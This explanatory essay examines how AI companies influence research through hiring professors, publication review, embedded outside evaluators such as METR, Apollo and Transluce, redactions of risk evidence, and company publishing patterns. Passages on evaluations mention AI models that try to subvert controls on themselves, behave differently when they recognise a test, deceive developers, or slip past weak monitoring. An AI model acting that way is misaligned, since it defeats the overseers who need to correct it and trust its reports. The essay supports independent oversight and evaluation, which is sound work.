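The public statements about these hires contain little about publishing. When the Federal Reserve named Jones to a task force on AI in July, Anthropic said he would serve as an independent expert, which means he doesn't represent the company there. That doesn't show whether he could publish a paper that Anthropic disliked, or tell the task force what he had seen in the company's usage data.

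A professor on leave from her university has some protection. If the company blocks her paper, she can resign and go back to a secure job, which most company researchers can't do. But her university can't release her from a nondisclosure agreement with the company. She could return with full academic freedom and still be unable to publish the paper, because the data in it are confidential.

Professors this well known could probably negotiate a right to publish after a short review, and state in each paper whether they had that right. Disclosing who could have blocked the paper would be at least as useful to readers as the usual funding disclosure.

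### Blocked papers and better data

Brad Carson, a former president of the University of Tulsa, told Tiku that former academics had sent him policy papers which their new employers in the tech industry had told them they couldn't publish. He compared the companies to Exxon, which he said would never let its staff write whatever they wanted about climate change. He didn't really blame the companies, because they are "not in the business of truth-telling", but he thought society lost something.

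Carson chairs a political fundraising group backed by Anthropic and by employees of other leading AI companies, so he isn't an obvious enemy of the industry. He also says he has the papers, which would be better evidence than a rumour. But he declined to name the companies, so nobody else can check how many papers there were, what they argued or why the companies blocked them. A company might block a paper because it shows that a product puts people out of work, or because it proposes a tax that readers would mistake for company policy. Carson or the authors could settle this by showing the papers to a reporter in confidence.

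Molly Kinder, a former Brookings Institution researcher who now runs an organisation on AI and workers, is confident that the new hires at Anthropic and Google will push their employers to release more data on jobs. Lawmakers are reluctant to act without more of this data. Pamela Mishkin also pushed for its release at OpenAI. But Kinder thinks the public will lose out if the new hires can't speak freely, since few experts both understand the technology well and have people's trust.

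Kinder's hope will be fairly easy to check, because anyone can see whether Google and Anthropic publish more detailed data in 2027 than they did before, although they might have published it anyway. Her fear is harder to check. If Imas rarely criticizes Google over the next two years, he might be under pressure, or he might simply think Google is doing a good job. A better test would be whether the professors criticize AI companies as often as they did before they were hired, and whether they leave out their own employers.

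Jack Clark, who heads Anthropic's internal think tank, the Anthropic Institute, said in May that its research produces better data for the world even when the findings are bad for AI. Anthropic has released some bad news, such as a scenario of mass unemployment by 2030, but outsiders can't tell whether it releases all of it. A hypothetical scenario is probably easier to approve than a finding that a named group of customers has already laid people off.

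Companies also gain authority from these hires. In late July, Google released a report finding that AI was helping workers rather than replacing them, and major news outlets repeated the finding in headlines. A similar report with a famous professor's name on it would be more persuasive. That is fine if the professor could have published the opposite result, but readers have no way to know whether that was possible.

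### Professors who stay out

Stephen Casper, a professor at Harvard's Kennedy School, argues that companies can narrow research without hiring anyone. He told Tiku that most people on his old floor at MIT could imagine working for Anthropic one day, and that this limits what they study and which policies they recommend. Without anyone telling her to, a doctoral student who hopes to join Anthropic might study a technical question about its models instead of writing a paper arguing that the government should break up AI companies.

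This is plausible and testable. Researchers could anonymously survey doctoral students about whether they had dropped a topic because of a possible employer, or compare what students in a field wrote about before and after AI companies began hiring from it. So far Casper has offered an impression of one floor of one university, and some of those students may want to work at Anthropic because they already agree with it.

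In May, Casper publicly promised never to work for a big technology company. A friend on Capitol Hill had told him that lawmakers prefer to talk to experts with ties to industry. If true, this would penalize the people with the least reason to please a company. Casper would still accept an AI company's money if it came through a third party, because federal science funding has become uncertain. He said it was hard to do AI research "without ever touching something that's questionable".

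Bharat Chandar, an economist at Stanford, and Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, also decided against working for an AI company. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (2026), they argue that expertise in AI is becoming concentrated in what they call the "Silicon Tower". Company researchers use models that are months ahead of the public's. OpenAI reports that AI agents there do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for each day of human labour. Chandar and Frazier warn that as professors and students leave for these companies, society may lose the expertise it needs to govern what the companies build.

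Their argument is also a reason to join. If the companies are months ahead, a professor who stays at Stanford will work with older models and less data, and her advice to a government may be out of date. But governments need some experts who aren't paid by the companies they regulate, and students need teachers.

Chandar's work suggests that outsiders can still learn important things about jobs. In 2025, with Erik Brynjolfsson and Ruyu Chen, he used records from ADP, a large payroll company, to show that employment had fallen among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. An AI company's usage data couldn't have shown this. But the study couldn't establish which employers had adopted AI or what they used it for, and AI companies could help answer those questions.

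### What happened to 42,000 AI researchers

*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of AI researchers' careers, linked a database of academic publications to US Census records. The database contained researchers' names, papers and affiliations, and the Census records, which draw on unemployment insurance, contained their employers and quarterly earnings. The study matched about 63% of the author entries on papers to a person in the Census records. It could therefore follow 42,000 people from 2001 to 2021, including people who had stopped publishing, whom earlier studies often lost track of.

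By 2019, 68% of the AI researchers in the study worked in industry, up from 48% in 2001. The study counted someone as an AI researcher if she had published more papers in AI or a neighbouring field, such as data science, than in any other field. "Industry" meant any employer other than a university or similar school, so it included hospitals as well as Google.

The pay gap between top-earning researchers in industry and those at universities grew from about $294,000 in 2001 to about $1.5 million in 2021, in 2015 dollars. At the 99th percentile of earnings, pay rose from about $595,000 to $1.94 million in industry, but only from $301,000 to $392,000 at universities. These figures leave out stock options that researchers hadn't yet exercised.

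Akcigit and colleagues studied how research changes after a move by comparing people who left a university for industry with people who moved from one university to another. They matched the two groups by field, age and year, using moves between 2004 and 2018. This comparison is sensible because people who change jobs tend to differ from people who stay. The table gives each group's average before the move, and the change three years after the move for those who went to industry, relative to the other group.

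| Yearly output | Before moving to industry | Before moving to another university | Relative change after moving to industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of publishing any paper | 65% | 66% | −30 percentage points |
| Number of papers | 2.09 | 3.39 | −65% |
| Chance of getting any patent | 4% | 3% | +6 percentage points |
| Number of patents | 0.06 | 0.04 | +530% |

The 530% increase in patents is from a low average of 0.06 a year, which means going from about one patent every 17 years to about one every two or three. The average researcher who moved published about 1.4 fewer papers a year and gained about 0.3 patents. The patent estimate is imprecise, and the new rate could be anywhere from roughly double to 18 times the old one. The estimated fall in papers is much more precise, at between 57% and 71%.

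A patent makes some research public, because the inventor has to describe the invention. But companies patent things they might sell. A finding that a chatbot makes teenagers lonelier isn't an invention, so a researcher who can't publish it in a paper can't disclose it through a patent either.

### Did the move cause the drop?

Before they moved, researchers who went to industry wrote about 1.3 fewer papers a year and earned about 37% less than those who changed universities. Many were probably still junior. If Akcigit and colleagues had compared the two groups only after the move, they would have blamed industry for a gap that partly existed before.

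Akcigit and colleagues avoided this by comparing each person's output with her own earlier output. If one researcher always writes two papers a year and another always writes three, that difference doesn't affect the comparison. The two groups also followed similar trends before moving. The researchers left out the year just before the move, since people may neglect their work while they look for a new job.

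This still can't rule out that researchers decided to publish less before they moved. Someone tired of writing papers may take a company job for that reason, and would have published less wherever she worked. The comparison group could also exaggerate the drop. People often change universities for jobs in which promotion depends on publishing, so they may publish more after moving. If they did, part of the 65% comes from that increase rather than from a decline among researchers who joined companies.

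Akcigit and colleagues found that the gap widened gradually, from about 25% in the year of the move to 49% a year later, 59% after two years and 65% after three. The new job could explain this pattern, because papers take time to appear and the first ones after a move were probably begun at the university. A gradual loss of interest in publishing could also explain it. A cleaner test would use a chance event, such as a hiring freeze, and compare researchers who joined just before it with those whose accepted job offers were cancelled.

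Most of the drop in publications is probably real, though, because companies mostly pay researchers to improve products, which leaves less time for papers. The data can't separate this lack of time from secrecy or publication review. A researcher who spends a year making a chatbot faster and one whose employer blocks a paper on the chatbot's faults both count as having published nothing.

The professors hired in 2026 may not follow the same pattern. The study ends before ChatGPT's release and doesn't cover economists or philosophers. It also counts researchers as having moved to industry only if they stayed there for four years, so it wouldn't include a professor who returned from leave after two. Google and Anthropic hired the economists partly to produce research for the public. They might publish as much as before but still avoid certain subjects, which a count of papers wouldn't show.

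Other research suggests that universities are losing some of their best young people. In *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"*, published on Schneier on Security, Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier cite a model based on nearly seven million papers. It estimated that highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry the next year than ten-year veterans with average citations. The ratio sounds more alarming than it should because the two groups differ in both career stage and citations. The estimate is consistent with the lower output that Akcigit and colleagues found, because a young researcher can have few papers and many citations.

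### What scientists give up in order to publish

In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern tried to measure how much scientists value the freedom to publish. Comparing salaries across companies doesn't work, because the best scientists tend to get both more money and more freedom. Suppose a star biologist turns down $120,000 at a company that bans publishing and takes $96,000 at one that allows it. A weaker biologist's only offer is $80,000, with no publishing. Comparing the jobs they took would suggest that freedom to publish comes with $16,000 more pay, even though the star gave up $24,000 for it.

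Stern surveyed biologists who were finishing postdoctoral work and had several job offers, and compared the offers each person received. Offers from employers that let scientists pursue and publish their own research paid less. This pattern disappeared when he compared offers without accounting for who had received them. Sanders and Schneier put the pay discount for industry jobs that allow publishing at roughly 20%.

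If AI researchers feel the same way, a company that restricts publishing has to offer higher salaries or lose some of them. Nicholas Carlini left Google DeepMind partly over its publication rules. But a 20% discount is small compared with the gap between university and company pay for top researchers. A professor who would give up $80,000 a year for the right to publish may still take a job that pays $1 million more without it. The biologists Stern studied were also choosing between ordinary jobs, decades before anyone offered AI researchers this much money.

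Freedom to publish can also be partial. An AI company could let an economist publish everything she finds about productivity but nothing about layoffs. She might honestly say the job allows publishing, and accept lower pay in exchange for that freedom.

### Who chooses the questions

In *Academic Freedom, Private-Sector Focus, and the Process of Innovation* (2008), Philippe Aghion, Mathias Dewatripont and Jeremy Stein model a different freedom, the freedom to choose what to work on. In their model, an idea has to pass through several stages before it becomes a product. A university lets its scientists choose their own direction, so they sometimes do work that doesn't move the idea toward a product. A company can make them work on the next stage, but scientists dislike this and want more pay in return.

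Suppose an idea has two stages left to complete. A scientist who works on the promising approach has a 50% chance of completing a stage. At a university, where she chooses her own approach, she picks the promising one 80% of the time, so her chance is 40%. The university pays her $100,000. At a company, there is a 20% chance that she will be forced onto an approach she dislikes, which would be as bad for her as losing $200,000. The company therefore has to pay her $40,000 more, or $140,000.

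If the finished product is worth $900,000, the last stage works out like this:

- At the company, it is worth 50% of $900,000 minus $140,000, or $310,000.
- At the university, it is worth 40% of $900,000 minus $100,000, or $260,000.

The company should do the last stage, but completing the stage before it produces a project worth only $310,000. At the company, that earlier stage has a 50% chance of success and the scientists cost $140,000, so it is worth $15,000. At the university, it has a 40% chance of success and the scientists cost $100,000, so it is worth $24,000. The university should do the earlier stage because, that far from the final payoff, its lower pay matters more than the company's better chance of success. Aghion and colleagues conclude that early research tends to belong in universities and later research in companies, and that companies can take over an idea too soon.

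The model supports some of the 2026 moves. If a mathematician's work is close to making AI systems safer, a company with the AI models and the computers may be the right place to finish it. The economists' moves fit the model less well. In the model, a scientist who leaves the path to the product produces nothing of value, but an economist at an AI company might leave that path to study whether the product puts people out of work. That research could be worth a lot to workers and governments and nothing to the company, so a manager who follows the model's logic would steer her away from it.

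### Shifting a field without censorship

Selective funding can shift a whole field even if companies let all researchers study and publish whatever they like. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner, 2017) shows how, using a model in which scientists use different methods, some of which happen to make a company's product look better. The company funds the scientists who already use those methods, which lets them run more experiments. Other scientists learn from the results, and newcomers copy the methods of the most productive scientists.

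Their main example is a group of heart drugs. Doctors gave them to people who had survived heart attacks, because studies showed that the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats. A later trial that counted deaths found that more patients died on the drugs than on a placebo. The earlier researchers had reported their results honestly, but they had measured heartbeats when they should have measured deaths, and drug companies had good reason to fund them.

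The same thing could happen in research on AI and jobs. Imagine 20 economists who each publish one study a year. Ten measure how much time AI saves workers, which tends to produce good news. The other ten track payrolls, which sometimes produces bad news. An AI company hires five from the first group and gives them data and assistants, so that each publishes four studies a year. The first group then publishes 25 studies a year, while the second still publishes 10. The share of studies about time saved rises from 50% to 71%, even though the economists are as honest as before.

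The effect can then grow. If two economists from each group retire and universities fill the four jobs in proportion to published work, about three of the new hires will measure time saved. That makes 11 economists measuring time saved and 9 following payrolls, and the first group's share of published work rises to 74%. The share would rise faster if students chose a method because it might get them hired, as Casper fears.

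All this depends on the hired economists publishing more. If their output fell by 65% instead, as it did for the AI researchers in the Census data, the first group would publish fewer than seven studies a year and its share would drop to about 40%, so hiring the optimists would make the published research more pessimistic overall. An increase in output seems more likely for economists at AI companies, because the companies want their reports to be read and have the staff to produce them quickly.

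It isn't clear that AI companies choose people this way. Imas, Jones and Korinek had all published work on the potential economic benefits of very advanced AI, which fits the model. But Korinek has also co-written work on mass unemployment, and a company looking only for reassurance would probably have picked someone else. Researchers could test this with published papers alone, by comparing the new hires' earlier work on job losses with that of equally prominent economists who didn't get offers.

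## Outside evaluators who work inside AI companies

A professor who joins an AI company can see its unreleased models but may need its permission to publish. Embedded evaluators are supposed to get similar access while working for an outside organisation. Anthropic and OpenAI both announced such arrangements in late 2026. Neither kept a general veto over reports by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, but both kept ways to remove confidential information. In November Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so the public got METR's judgement without many of the facts behind it.

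Outside organisations used to test models mostly once they were finished, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing misses too much. A model can do harm inside the company long before its release, and the danger also depends on how well the company monitors it. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo, which studies whether models work against their developers, says that testing a finished model couldn't have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier.

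### What the companies asked for

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control." Days later OpenAI promised evaluators "editorial independence." On 13 October Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies were privately seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish.

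The companies feared that evaluators working in their offices would take secrets to rivals. The measures under discussion included having company staff watch the evaluators and barring them from working inside two companies at once. An observer might prevent a leak, but an engineer who wants to tell an evaluator that a safeguard doesn't work may keep quiet if a colleague is listening.

Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before already chose their own methods, findings and what to publish. New firms, however, need Anthropic's approval for their reports until they know its models better. OpenAI said it wasn't asking to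 approve whole reports. It normally removes confidential details, and evaluators can say when it has cut a lot.

Reuters' sources were anonymous, but Anthropic's reply confirms part of their account. A right to sign off on a report is editorial control, even if temporary. A new firm could well misunderstand Anthropic's models, but Anthropic could correct mistakes by commenting on a draft, without having the final say.

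### Anthropic's agreement with METR

Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving "employee-like access". The company said it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Evaluators would see this material and publish their evidence and conclusions about the risks.

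Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that the company can't veto their findings but can require passages to be removed before publication.

Anthropic likened the team to the examiners who work inside large banks. But those examiners work for a regulator that can order a bank to change, while METR is there at Anthropic's invitation. The comparison applies mainly to the team's access, since the public doesn't normally see bank examiners' detailed findings either.

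Anthropic also says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially. METR took no payment for its work there in the autumn, only free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Accenture, a consulting firm also evaluating Anthropic, does get paid. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is big enough to survive losing one client, but it sells services to large companies and has reason to keep them happy.

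### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Each covers a different part of OpenAI's safety work.

Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Under the main terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it cannot ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo is therefore much freer to publish unfavourable findings than someone bound by a non-disparagement clause.

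Apollo has less freedom to publish what employees tell it. If an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week, Apollo can publish this only after OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, perhaps from logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule keeps gossip out of the report, but it also lets OpenAI keep out true information that Apollo can't establish independently.

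METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for success at tasks. METR can set its own priorities and test versions of the model saved during the run. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to a second study, in which METR would examine OpenAI's monitoring systems.

Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how models behave, will have staff embedded at OpenAI for six weeks, starting in early December. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms in unusual detail. The staff will review OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. They will have access to a handful of models, including at least one otherwise limited to OpenAI's own staff, and can read the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides whether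 to grant further access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

But Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI hasn't released. If it found that such a model lied to its developers, it would have to leave this out of the public report. Apollo argues for embedded evaluators on the grounds that serious risks can arise before release, but Transluce has agreed not to publish evidence of such risks in unreleased models.

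Goodfire develops methods for examining what happens inside a model. It will share its findings mainly with OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish some. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work. That seems like a fair description, but the work could still make OpenAI's models safer.

The table compares the terms. "Unclear" means that the public accounts leave the point open.

| Agreement | Who chooses the scope | Who may redact | Who may delay publication | Who may veto | Who pays |
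|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | METR chooses its methods | Anthropic | Unclear | Nobody | No fee; Anthropic gives free use of its models |
| Anthropic and new evaluators | Unclear | Anthropic | Anthropic, by not signing off | Anthropic, while they learn how its models work | Anthropic pays Accenture |
| OpenAI and Apollo | Agreed jointly | OpenAI may request it | OpenAI may request it | Nobody for the whole report; OpenAI can block unconfirmed staff remarks | Unclear |
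| OpenAI and METR | Agreed jointly; METR sets priorities within one training run | OpenAI | OpenAI may request it | Nobody | Unclear |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Agreed jointly; OpenAI decides on further access | OpenAI may request it | OpenAI may request it | Nobody for the whole report, but no results on unreleased models | No fee; OpenAI covers computing costs |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Agreed jointly | OpenAI | OpenAI may request it | Nobody | Unclear |

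If OpenAI delays a report about a model and releases the model in the meantime, people will start using it without the warning.

### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

In September Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce says its access isn't comparable, and several safety researchers made the same complaint to the broadcaster NPR. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

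Apollo can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This is a serious restriction because an employee with bad news may not want managers to know she is talking to an evaluator. Von Arx said employees help evaluators find their blind spots.

OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. The company says the programme meets its commitments under an accord that AI companies signed at the White House. Mowshowitz finds this plausible but says the programme falls short of Altman's promise. He also gives OpenAI credit for choosing good evaluators when nobody was forcing it to.

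### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR's October review of Anthropic shows what a reader can learn from an evaluator who has seen more than the public. Anthropic had published its *Risk Report* (2026) in August. Part of the report argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning by pursuing aims their developers didn't intend. Anthropic says that the models probably can't do much harm covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably stop most kinds of catastrophic harm anyway. One of those safeguards is monitoring the behavior of the copies of Claude that its own staff use.

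Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on behalf of METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using the internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They put less weight on the safeguards and on Anthropic's efforts to train the models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

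The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. Because of these examples, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Although the overall verdict stayed the same, the withheld examples could matter much more for Anthropic's next models than for the ones METR reviewed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 2% chance that a model is capable of causing a catastrophe, a 10% chance that it would try, and a 20% chance that monitoring would miss the attempt. Multiplied together, these give a risk of 0.04%. If monitoring would actually miss 60% of attempts, the risk is 0.12%, which is still small. But if a later model has a 50% chance of being capable enough, someone who believes monitoring misses only 20% of attempts would put the risk at 1% when it is actually 3%.

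Readers of the public report and METR's review can infer that the monitoring had weaknesses and that METR didn't think these made the July models very dangerous. They can't tell how many incidents there were, how serious they were or whether Anthropic has fixed the cause. They also can't check whether another expert would have drawn the same conclusion from the incidents as METR did.

METR did this review under older terms, without embedded access. Anthropic could have vetoed it or redacted any part, but did neither. METR made minor changes after feedback from Anthropic and kept all its conclusions. Even without redactions, METR's text may not include everything METR saw.

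### When the evidence is a trade secret

METR published its next major assessment on 5 November. Anthropic no longer had a veto, but it redacted much more than before. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They held about 15 interviews and saw internal data on computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

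The speed matters for safety because a company whose AI builds better AI may have less time to notice and fix problems. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised METR. The published evidence includes scores on an index that combines many benchmarks. These scores have been growing 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), but the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

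METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for METR's conclusions about risk. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could share its main conclusions freely, and it added a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

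Anthropic's reason is commercial, but there is also a safety argument for the redactions. Suppose its researchers had found a training method that doubled the rate of improvement. The method would be good evidence that AI was advancing dangerously fast, but publishing it would let every competitor go faster too. METR could report the doubling without the method, but then readers couldn't check whether the method explained it. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. A second group of experts would be especially useful here, but they can't see the evidence.

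Trade secrecy is a weaker explanation for another gap between what Anthropic knew and what it published. In its public report in August, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

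The public sentence matched Anthropic's best guess but left out the uncertainty, and admitting that uncertainty wouldn't have taught a competitor anything about training models. Readers learned of the difference because METR had read the private version and could write about it. In a separate paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

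### Who should settle a disputed redaction?

As a partial remedy, the agreements already let evaluators disclose that a redaction affected their conclusions. This warns readers, but they still have to trust the evaluator's judgement. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that this isn't enough, because the science of how people might lose control of AI is too young. There is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control, and a model that scores well on an alignment test may only have learned to pass it. Accountants can certify a company's books because they broadly agree on how to check them, but evaluators of AI risk have no such agreement, so Cotra wants the evidence itself to be public.

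Companies can probably publish more than they do now, though publishing everything would give away real secrets. In November OpenAI released data on how well successive models predict text, which Mowshowitz called an "excellent sign". A company can also publish a trend without its absolute values, or describe an incident without the details that would help a competitor.

Another remedy is to let someone other than the company decide what has to stay secret. In March 2026, METR assessed five redactions in an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by one of its models. It thought disclosing any of the five would have had some downside for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk. But METR can't be a neutral judge when Anthropic redacts METR's own report, because METR is then a party to the dispute.

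OpenAI's agreement with Transluce comes closer to arbitration. Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or go directly to the committee. The committee will also receive the complete report, including any results on unreleased models. The committee is independent of the managers who ask for redactions, but it isn't fully neutral because it belongs to the foundation that oversees OpenAI.

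A retired judge with a technical adviser, both bound to secrecy, could serve as a fully neutral arbiter. The company would have to explain how a rival could use the disputed passage, and the evaluator would have to explain why readers needed it. The arbiter could then keep the passage, remove it or order a less specific version, with a deadline so that a long dispute couldn't block publication. Judges similarly read disputed documents before deciding who else may see them, as happened with Meta's messages about its research on teenagers.

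An independent arbiter would be hard to find, because many people who understand the evidence well enough to judge it have worked for an AI company or hope to. Companies also give evaluators access voluntarily, so one that lost an important ruling might show them less the next time. An arbiter would therefore work much better if a law required the access, or if several companies agreed to the same rules and couldn't easily drop them.

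### Researchers who only use the products

Most researchers outside AI companies will never get this kind of access, so they study the models as ordinary customers, whom companies can also restrict. *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* (Dent, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic withdrew a policy that had discreetly hampered researchers who used Claude Fable 5, then a new model, to create competing AI models. The policy did not restrict publishing findings about Claude. Many companies would object to customers using their product to build a rival, and Anthropic could have openly refused to help. Hampering the work discreetly was worse for research, because a scientist whose own model trained badly might have blamed her method, and anyone measuring how well Fable 5 could develop AI might have underestimated it.

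## What companies' published papers cover and leave out

Most of the evidence so far comes from people who complained, leaked documents or sued. Another way to look for missing research is to compare what AI companies and universities publish. In one large count, 4% of companies' papers on generative AI dealt with high-stakes subjects such as medicine, misinformation and persuasion, compared with 6% of universities' papers. Because the universities' share was also low, the companies' low share may not be a sign of restriction. Companies have also published a lot of bad news since 2025, mostly about models that misbehaved and much less about harm to customers.

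### Counting 9,439 papers

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) draws on 9,439 papers about generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington).

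To find papers on safety and reliability, the researchers searched titles and abstracts for words such as "bias", "risk" and "testing". About half the papers matched. An OpenAI language model then rejected most of these and sorted the remaining 1,178 into eight topics. Each paper could have only one topic.

Strauss and colleagues also divided the credit for joint papers. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, the company got credit for half a paper. Counted this way, the companies published 1,527 papers and the universities 3,578. Google published 969 of the companies' papers and Microsoft 369, while Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had just over 60 each. Findings about "company papers" are therefore mostly about Google and Microsoft. Meta's total is probably too low, because the researchers didn't collect papers from its website.

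Safety and reliability made up a larger share of companies' papers (16%) than of universities' papers (12%), and other researchers cited the company papers much more often. But the companies concentrated on alignment (training models to behave as people intend) and testing. Most of this work concerns models before release. In the whole collection, only four papers dealt with how companies moderate and filter what a released model produces.

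Strauss and colleagues report that company research on ethics and bias has declined, and that only academics now pay attention to these topics. Bias here means unjustified differences in how a model treats people, for example by race, gender or age. Such differences could seriously harm patients if a hospital used the model to decide whom to see first.

"Only academics" is probably too strong. Each paper was assigned one topic, so a company paper that tested a model for racial bias could count as testing, and one that trained the bias away could count as alignment. Strauss and colleagues note that companies increasingly treat bias as part of a model's personality, to be fixed before release. Some of the decline may therefore be a change in how the work is labeled. OpenAI may also have had little ethics research to cut. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) tracked keywords in the company's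 publications and found that safety and risk dominated, while ethics was marginal throughout.

### What the 4% measures

To find research on high-stakes subjects, Strauss and colleagues searched all the generative AI papers for another set of keywords. They found 67 company papers and 217 university papers. The last column of the table shows how many papers companies would have published on each subject at the universities' rate.

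| Subject | University papers | Company papers | Company papers at the universities' rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 23 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 23 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 15 |
| Accuracy | 28 | 24 | 12 |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 16 | 6 | 7 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 7 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 | 6 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1 |

If companies had published these papers at the universities' overall rate, they would have published about 93 instead of 67. That is about 26 fewer papers in just over five years, or about five fewer a year across all five companies.

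The shortfall is in medicine, misinformation and finance, which also fits poorly with a theory of suppression. A company would presumably worry most about research on whether its chatbot manipulates people or copied somebody's book. On those subjects, companies published about as much as universities, relative to their size, although the numbers are tiny. They published twice as much on accuracy, which customers care about. Some of the shortfall is probably a division of labour, since universities have medical schools and finance departments.

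The keywords are also a poor measure of harm. A search for "financial" will catch a paper on a model that reads annual reports for investors. Only 18% of the finance papers and 26% of the medical ones were about safety. The search for worrying behaviour used words such as "sycophancy", "addictive" and "persuasive", so it would miss a paper that referred instead to loneliness or dependence. It could easily miss a study like OpenAI's trial with MIT, which found that heavier users of ChatGPT were lonelier. The list also has no words for wages or layoffs.

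Strauss and colleagues also left out system cards, the reports that companies publish about a new model's abilities and risks. These reports contain much of what companies disclose about their models' bad behaviour. The 4% is therefore a rough estimate of the share of papers that mention certain subjects, and doesn't measure how much companies reveal about harm.

### Why universities leave similar gaps

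University researchers don't need a company's permission to publish, so company restrictions on staff can't explain why universities reached only 6%. But that low figure doesn't excuse the companies' 4%, because academics mostly lack usage data, and the companies that hold it have less reason to publish what they find. If academics had the same data, they might have reached 15%, and the companies' 4% would look much worse.

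In the survey by Bo and colleagues, researchers in AI safety and ethics rated lack of time as the biggest obstacle to studying people, followed by lack of funding and lack of participants. One interviewee described a colleague who ran large studies of people and wanted to go back to computer benchmarks, which can produce a good result in a few months. Companies have more money, but their researchers can also be tempted to choose benchmarks because they are faster.

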